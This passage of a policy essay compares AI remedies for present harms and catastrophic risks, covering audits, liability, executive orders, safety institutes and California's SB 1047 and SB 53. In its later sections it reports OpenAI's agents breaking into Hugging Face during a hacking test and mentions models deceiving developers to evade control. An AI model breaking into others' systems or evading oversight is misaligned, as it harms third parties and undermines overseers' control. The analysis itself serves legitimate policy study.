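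Whether whistleblower protection serves both present harms and catastrophic risks depends on which reports the law covers. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and releasing a badly tested model may be legal. A new law could close that gap for people who warn of mass deaths but still leave out an engineer worried about users harming themselves. If it applied only to frontier developers, it would also leave out a caseworker who noticed that welfare software was wrongly cutting off claimants.

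### Liability and insurance

Audits and liability can strengthen each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit lets a company show, before anything goes wrong, that it took reasonable care. Published results can also help people harmed by a system. New York doesn't require an employer to act on an impact ratio of 0.75, but a rejected applicant could use that figure in a discrimination case. But courts would have to check what an audit had tested, because a clean report on biological weapons shouldn't help a company defend itself in a case about a suicide.

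The two agendas also need different defendants. If a developer runs its own chatbot or agents, it is the obvious company to sue when they do damage. In hiring, the employer makes the decision, and Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit even if a vendor built the tool. A law that made only frontier developers liable would do little for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

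Insurance could partly solve the problem of damage too large for a company to pay for. If the law made the company worth $500 billion carry another $500 billion in cover, it and its insurers could pay for a fifth of the $5 trillion in damage it risked causing, instead of a tenth. Most of the loss would still fall on other people. Insurers also need past losses to set a price, and they have them for discrimination claims, which arrive every year, but not for AI catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms. Liability backed by insurance is therefore a better remedy for present harms, although it gives developers some reason to be careful about catastrophic ones.

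### Resilience

Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

Some resilience measures work whatever the cause of the harm. A hospital with offline backups can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a teenager, a criminal gang or an escaped AI agent carried it out. A bank that telephones customers before large transfers can stop some deepfake scams. Hospitals and banks can adopt these measures without settling the argument about superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related point in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight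 First Amendment Institute in 2025. They warned that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary, if powerful, technology.

A safety researcher could answer that backups are of little use against an adversary clever enough to find and destroy them, and that nobody recovers from extinction. Resilience also does less for people who suffer discrimination. A quick appeal to a human would help someone wrongly refused a loan by software, but preventing the mistake would be fairer because the person would not have to notice it and fight it.

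The case for spending on resilience is stronger if Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, because the same spending could then reduce present harms and make collapse less likely.

### Remedies that conflict

Some measures against catastrophe could make present harms worse. Limits on open model weights, for example, would hinder independent researchers who look for bias. White-box access for auditors is a partial compromise, since it lets outsiders study a model without giving everyone a copy. Goyal and colleagues distinguish a small group of evaluators who work inside companies and see a great deal from a larger group of outsiders who are more independent but see less. Someone has to choose who gets the greater access, and critics of the industry may doubt that they would be chosen.

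Licences for a few large firms raise a similar problem. A regulator can inspect five companies more thoroughly than five hundred, and in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, fewer competitors usually meant less danger. But licences could also protect the licensed firms from smaller rivals and leave the public more dependent on them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough audits are more expensive, so a strict audit rule could also favour the richest firms. Adding duties on discrimination and child safety could make a licence more useful to the AI ethics community, but it wouldn't disperse the companies' power.

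Monitoring creates a less obvious conflict. To catch a user who wants help with a biological weapon, a company may have to scan millions of private conversations, and opponents of surveillance have good reason to worry about that. They have much less reason to object when a company monitors its own agents during tests, which might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

The ratings here are rough judgements of each remedy's spillover.

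| Remedy | Overlap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and legal protection for auditors | High | Both kinds of auditor need them |
| Deeper access for auditors | Medium to high | It exposes dishonest companies, but bias audits may gain more from data |
| The tests themselves | Low | An impact ratio and a hacking trial need different skills and evidence |
| A common form for reporting flaws | High | It can accept almost any fault, though dangerous details must stay private |
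| Mandatory incident reports | Medium | Discrimination often has no single incident to report |
| Whistleblower protection | High if broad, low if limited to catastrophe | The law's wording decides which warnings count |
| Liability and insurance | Medium | Both work best when victims can sue and the defendant can pay |
| Resilience | Medium | It helps against attacks and fraud, less against bias or extinction |
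| Limits on open weights | Conflict | They hinder misuse and independent research alike |
| Licences for a few large firms | Conflict | They make inspection easier but concentrate power |
| Scanning users' conversations | Conflict | It can catch misuse but extends surveillance |

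## Government orders and international reports that name both

Since 2023, several official documents have mentioned discrimination and biological weapons within a few pages of each other. But governments often name harms without assigning anyone to prevent them, and a remedy protects people only if somebody has a duty to apply it. If the aim was to address both concerns, each should have received its own rules or institutions, and those should have survived about equally well.

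### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. In it, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and could also displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security.

The order's new duties for AI developers applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning those that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or deceiving people to escape their control. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and what testers found when they tried to make the models do something dangerous.

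Until officials chose a different threshold, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. The thresholds for models and clusters fit together, because a cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would use enough computing power to train a reportable model in

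10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs take longer because they do not reach full capacity, but the government would still have known about the machines as well as the models. Software that ranks job applicants or tenants needs a tiny fraction of that computing power, so its makers did not have to report anything.

For present harms, Biden mostly asked agencies to write guidance and reports. The Labor Department had a year to tell federal contractors how to avoid discrimination when hiring with AI. It also had to publish advice for employers on workplace surveillance and job losses, and other agencies would then "consider" encouraging employers to follow it. The housing department had to explain when tenant-screening software might break the law, and the attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Biden only encouraged financial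 regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias.

The law explains much of this difference, though critics could take it as proof that present harms came second. A president needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies, and Biden had one for the reporting rules, the Defense Production Act. Discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, so guidance on how existing laws applied to software had some force. The order's definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators, so Biden encouraged them to act instead of instructing them.

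He was much firmer about the government's own software. He told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies would have to test for discrimination, tell people that AI was being used, and let a human reconsider a bad decision. The health department also had to publish a plan for the software that states and cities use in its benefit programmes, covering unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. These provisions mattered far more to someone whose benefits an algorithm had cut off than the rules on frontier models did.

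Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. He then told officials to review every action agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation covered both the duties on frontier developers and the civil rights provisions.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed his order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they said that issues including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy needed attention and were all "critically important". They also warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm if people misused them or lost control of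 them.

The governments made detailed plans only for frontier models. They agreed on an agenda for identifying frontier risks and developing policies to deal with them, promised to support an international network of researchers on frontier safety, and said they would meet again. For bias and privacy, they welcomed the work of existing international bodies and made a general promise to cooperate on the broad range of AI's risks. The declaration imposed no binding duties on companies for either set of risks.

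A defender could say that a new effort would add more on loss of control, where international work had barely begun, than on privacy and human rights, which already had regulators and other bodies. That is a good reason to hold a specialised summit, but the defence would be more convincing if the governments had also offered the older bodies money or new powers. The declaration is probably the clearest example of what critics mean by the rejoinder, since its signatories called both concerns urgent and built something new for only one.

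### Two editions of the same report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, helped develop modern neural networks, as Hinton did. Governments can learn from the report which risks a large group of experts considers worth attention, but it makes no policy recommendations and creates no duties.

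The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered present harms and catastrophic risks fairly evenly. This first edition, by 96 experts, had eleven pages on AI's risks to the environment, ten on loss of control and eight on bias. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a different table of contents.

| Subject | Own section in January 2025 | Own section in February 2026 |
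|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Fake content and its criminal uses | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Yes | No |

According to a footnote in the second edition, the first also covered bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes in his foreword that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He says they did so because careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report complements other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

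Both reasons have merit. Governments already have good evidence that algorithms can discriminate, so another summary might change little, but they have few reliable guides to loss of control. The second reason depends on the UN panel examining bias and privacy as thoroughly, and on ministers reading its work as closely. People who suffer those harms would then lose nothing from the division of labour, which would otherwise only make the subjects less prominent.

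People who had spent years trying to connect the two concerns helped write the report, so it would be wrong to describe the change as safety researchers pushing everyone else out. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had argued in 2020 against sorting AI's problems into near-term and long-term. The writing group also included Kasirzadeh, who wants equal attention for social harms that build up, and Stix. The report does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views, so contributing to it doesn't prove that they favoured the narrower scope.

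The new edition still covers several present harms. Bengio and colleagues describe people already using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. They say some emerging risks have already caused documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Discrimination by hiring tools is as well documented as AI-assisted fraud, but it falls outside the new scope because it doesn't depend on the latest capabilities.

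### The European code

The European Union made a similar choice in its AI Act of 2024, which requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and significant for the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Independent experts then drafted a Code of Practice to show companies how to comply.

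The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a list of further risks that companies could consider, and civil-society groups objected. The final code, published that July, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include threats to privacy and non-discrimination, but companies first judge for themselves whether such a threat is systemic.

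The Act's definition partly explains the result, since discrimination is rarely specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act also has separate rules for AI used in hiring, credit and welfare, which should protect a job applicant better than a code for frontier developers would. Still, if thousands of employers build their hiring tools on the same model, a bias in that model could affect applicants at all of them. A developer that decides this risk is not systemic may never look for the bias.

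### The institutes change their names

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

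Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later he told Parliament, in a statement published as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name reflected the priorities its staff had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said the government couldn't ignore the possibility that AI models themselves could be dangerous without any malicious user, which meant that loss of control remained part of the institute's work.

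Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was, however, "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If Kyle was right that bias had never been central, the immediate loss was small. But Kyle had also ruled out expanding the government institute to address both concerns, and a prize competition has none of that institute's expertise in examining the most advanced models.

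The institute still works on some present harms. Its remit covers a criminal who uses a cloned voice to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, but not biased software that refuses her a loan. Kyle kept harms that a government can treat as crime or as threats to national security, and left out unfair treatment by lawful businesses and public offices. This division has little to do with whether a harm is happening now or might happen later.

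In the weeks before Trump took office, trade groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others urged Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and make it permanent (Bloomberg Government, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*). In February 2025, the new administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Axios (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new.

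That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its other tasks included protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

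MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the decision on behalf of an advocacy group, saying that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. That is true of its tests for weapons and hacking, but less clearly true of loss of control, which Lutnick didn't mention and which is harder to call "demonstrable". Biden's definition of a dangerous model had explicitly covered models that could evade human control, so the AI safety community also had reason to feel that the government had dropped part of its agenda.

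The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses CAISI, made a similar change to a consortium it had founded in 2023, which brought together more than 280 organisations to work on AI safety standards. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI.

One of the consortium's six groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, still has bias in its name. It aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and its list of problems covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not discrimination. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security. A third group will write templates for documenting datasets and models, which could help people look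 for bias as much as for dangerous capabilities if companies fill them in and publish them.

### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licences.

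The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based only on classified tests of their ability to hack. A model would not qualify for being good at designing pathogens or for tending to resist human control. Trump didn't mention discrimination, privacy or workers' rights in the order.

He also offered some real protection against present harms. Agencies must make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Like Kyle's reform in Britain, though, these measures focus on security. They help patients whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack, but not patients whom hospital software wrongly ranks as low priority.

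Industry objections weakened the scheme. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30. PPC Land (2026) relays an account that Trump delayed signing the earlier draft after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey called the cut a "minor win for the tech industry". He added that the order was otherwise much like the earlier drafts, and that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

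### The Manchester Compact

Britain's newest proposal returns to the fear that dominated Bletchley. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

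- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham doesn't name discrimination, privacy or labour abuses, though his wording could cover them. "Incidents" could include a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, and independent experts could check a model for bias. Whether such harms are covered depends largely on the detailed standards, which the AI Security Institute will publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Because Kyle told the institute not to focus on bias, its staff will probably write about loss of control and misuse unless ministers ask for more.

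A suspected AI-assisted cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, had given Burnham a second reason to act. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and promised to pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures could make claimants' payments and personal records safer, but they do not address whether the government's software treats claimants fairly.

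The compact may also come before domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the UK government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required very little of them. The US government has made resisting foreign regulation part of CAISI's job, so a compact that Washington accepts may be narrow and is unlikely to include rules on discrimination.

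### Why present harms lost ground

The change of president is by far the best explanation for the revocation of Biden's order and for what followed. If talk of catastrophe had pushed present harms aside, one would expect Trump to have kept the duties on frontier developers and dropped only the civil rights provisions. Instead, he revoked the whole order at once, and when he returned to frontier models 16 months later, he made the scheme voluntary and limited it to hacking.

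Putting the two concerns in separate documents probably wouldn't have saved the federal protections against discrimination either, because the administration is also challenging a state law against it. Elon Musk's company xAI is suing to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department has intervened in the lawsuit, following a White House order on national AI policy.

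Lobbying had a more mixed effect. It appears to have shortened the government's access to new models, which weakened a measure against serious cyberattacks. But the trade groups also lobbied to keep the American safety institute. A public body that tests models by voluntary agreement gives companies expert help and some credibility, and burdens them much less than binding rules. Industry therefore had reason to support one part of the catastrophic-risk agenda while resisting stricter parts, but the campaign gave no similar support to work on present harms.

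In Britain, the evidence points to foreign policy and economic growth, though less conclusively. Labour had been in office for seven months when Kyle renamed the institute, so a new government doesn't explain the timing well. He announced the new name days after a Paris summit where the American vice president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Fortune (2025) notes that Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name, which shows how much he wanted the industry's cooperation, but not that Anthropic or anyone else asked him to exclude bias.

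The focus on catastrophe is partly responsible for the international documents' emphasis on frontier risks. At Bletchley, governments agreed on a research network for these risks more than a year before Trump returned to office. Bengio's team, which says it had full discretion over the content, then chose a narrower scope for its second report. Neither decision removed an existing protection, but both directed new expertise towards frontier risks.

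Those early choices also made present harms easier to drop, because the joint declarations created little on them that later ministers would have had to repeal. Kyle could exclude bias from the British institute's work in one sentence because no part of the institute depended on it. If the governments at Bletchley had also founded a body to investigate algorithmic discrimination, he would have had to close it or defend its budget in public.

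## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and their coalitions

Coalitions are a better test than speeches of whether people who say "both" mean it. A head of government can easily mention discrimination and biological weapons in the same speech, but supporting another group's bill takes lobbyists' time and uses up favours with legislators. In California, unions, youth groups and children's advocates joined AI safety researchers in supporting bills on catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. The unions also had their own bills on AI at work, which their partners could have supported in return.

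### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. At the time, other states were passing laws against deceptive or discriminatory AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that SB 1047 had a different aim from efforts to curb misinformation, abuse or discrimination.

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a computing cost of over $100 million. According to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, it also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying such a model. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described these models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

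Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model committed on its own also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered other harms of similar gravity.

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests, all before training began. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add safeguards, and they could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

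If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it for a first offence, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum was $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for later ones.

Some provisions would have been useful even without a threat of catastrophe. The bill would have protected employees who reported violations and started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers who couldn't afford to rent one. The June version would also have required developers to publish uniform prices and banned anticompetitive ones, limiting how large firms could use their market power.

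The committee began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction. The bill's safety duties covered only the catastrophic dangers.

### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 (Morgan Lewis, 2024). In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he feared that a law limited to the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data.

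The last complaint could have come from the AI ethics community, which has long argued that a simple program can ruin someone's life if an employer or a court relies on it. But Newsom didn't apply the principle consistently. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, and then vetoed a bill on one kind of critical decision, firing workers. The burden each bill placed on business is probably a better guide to his choices.

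After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to recommend a policy. They reported in June 2025 and favoured "trust but verify", under which companies would design their own precautions but have to disclose them and report what went wrong. Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month to follow their advice (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

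### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

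SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

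Suppose a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 people over a year. The deaths would exceed the threshold but would not have happened in a single incident, so a developer's framework would not have to address them. A biased hiring model that rejected 100,000 qualified women would fall far outside the definition.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test models, add safeguards and withhold any that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
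| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes, if the legislature funds it |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |

The law was weaker than Wiener had planned. To meet opponents' objections, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large companies from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for a company at that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, connects the changes with lobbying by the technology industry.

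Legislators also narrowed the whistleblower protection. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors, so an outside tester who finds something alarming has no protection under it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that these limits came in late amendments. Protected employees can report catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53. An engineer who thinks a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would have to rely on other laws.

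### Who supported the bills, and what they wanted

Three groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped to develop the bill and lobbied for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

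By September 2025, SB 53 had more than 50 registered supporters:

- **Unions:** the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a district council of iron workers.
- **Youth and children's groups:** the Young People's Alliance, Youth Power Project, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Common Sense Media.
- **Women's and girls' groups:** All Girls Allowed and Rights4Girls.
- **Consumer, privacy and technology-equity groups:** the Center for Digital Democracy, Oakland Privacy, Tech Oversight California and TechEquity Action.
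- **Safety groups:** the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The list resembles the agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, in which people support a specific measure for different reasons. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the sponsors emphasized disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers as ways to learn more about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also argued that CalCompute would "democratize AI research" by giving universities and small companies access to computing power.

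Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns against corporate abuses, supported SB 1047 because of what had happened with social media. It argued that if the state had acted 20 years earlier to make companies like Facebook show that their products were safe, it could have prevented much of the damage to elections and mental health. This argument doesn't depend on believing that AI might kill everyone.

The unions had practical reasons to support SB 53. Their members include people who might need whistleblower protection, and the bill gave "impacted workforce labor organizations" three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan the CalCompute cluster. Another three go to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The body must also recommend ways to prioritize existing public employees when staffing the cluster. These provisions are a concession to partners outside the AI safety community, though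 their value depends on whether the state pays for the cluster.

Anthropic supported SB 53 as well. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt developers to weaken their safety programmes, and that common disclosure rules would create "a level playing field". It also said the law would formalize things it and several other companies already did. Anthropic therefore had little to lose, and some rivals might have had to do more. This makes its support weaker evidence that the law is demanding, though its argument about competition may still be right.

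### Opponents and absentees

Business groups led the opposition to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. An industry coalition argued in a letter published by CCIA (2024) that the bill's effects would reach "far beyond 'Big Tech'" to independent laboratories and academics.

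The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), reported that AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had also written against the bill. Eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to reject it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in 2026 that they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna still thinks regulation is better done at the federal level.

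Every registered opponent of SB 53 in the Assembly committee's list was a business group. One of them, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a version of the distraction argument, complaining that the bill would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks "rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The argument isn't wrong because a trade group makes it, but it would carry more weight from an organisation that wanted strict rules on those harms. Chamber of Progress also described the bill's paperwork as a burden on innovation.

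The University of California, by contrast, registered its support for SB 53. It also stood to host CalCompute.

The committee's list of supporters and opponents doesn't include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute or AI Now. Their absence isn't proof that they objected, since national organisations ignore most state bills and committees don't record why a group stays out of a debate. One plausible reason is that SB 53 offered them very little, since it does nothing about surveillance, bias or police use of AI. Oakland Privacy, which is also concerned with surveillance, did support the bill.

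The SB 53 coalition therefore included many organisations that work on present harms, but not some of the most prominent critics of the AI safety community. Those critics might have had more reason to join if the bill had protected contractors or required reports about chatbots that endanger users. But these provisions would probably have given the industry more reasons to fight the bill, and Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had already been vetoed.

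### SB 53's record so far

SB 53's reporting rules got their first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

His answer is understandable given the law's wording. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and nobody was hurt. In the round of amendments that removed the audits, legislators had also narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

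Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's June 2024 version supports this fairly well, because it covered both the critical failure of a company's controls and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition. Wiener is also not a neutral judge, since he was running for Congress when he said this and had received substantial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

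A report within 72 hours would not have prevented the attack. Required audits might have done more, as Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argues. An auditor could have asked why OpenAI was running hacking tests without the software that reads its models' reasoning, but only if the audit covered internal testing in enough detail.

The state can also act under SB 53 if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, whether or not the developer has to report an incident. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He has said he is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general, so he may rely on a law other than SB 53.

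Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", a law meant to make companies more transparent. The public should learn a little more from the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which are due by 1 January 2027. But the summaries will be anonymous and combined, so readers may not be able to tell which company had a problem.

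*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more optimistic. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it also says that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar helped write both this report and the earlier recommendations on which SB 53 is based, so the report's concern about incident information is more persuasive than its praise for the law. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

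### The workplace bills

In October 2025, shortly after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. Those two decisions are weak evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms. SB 53 put its heaviest duties on a few rich companies, several of which already did much of what it required, while SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the state. A governor worried about the cost to business had a reason to treat the bills differently even if he cared equally about both kinds of harm. In 2024 Newsom had done the reverse, signing bills on deepfakes and vetoing SB 1047.

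The unions returned in 2026 with nine AI bills. They told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that his decisions would affect whether they supported him. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom had signed seven by the 30 September deadline.

SB 947, the successor to SB 7, stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire someone. If a warehouse's software flags a worker as too slow, a manager can't approve the dismissal on that basis alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), citing CNBC, a human reviewer must corroborate a decision based mainly on AI with other information, such as personnel files. The worker must also receive a written notice that describes the data used and names someone who can explain the decision.

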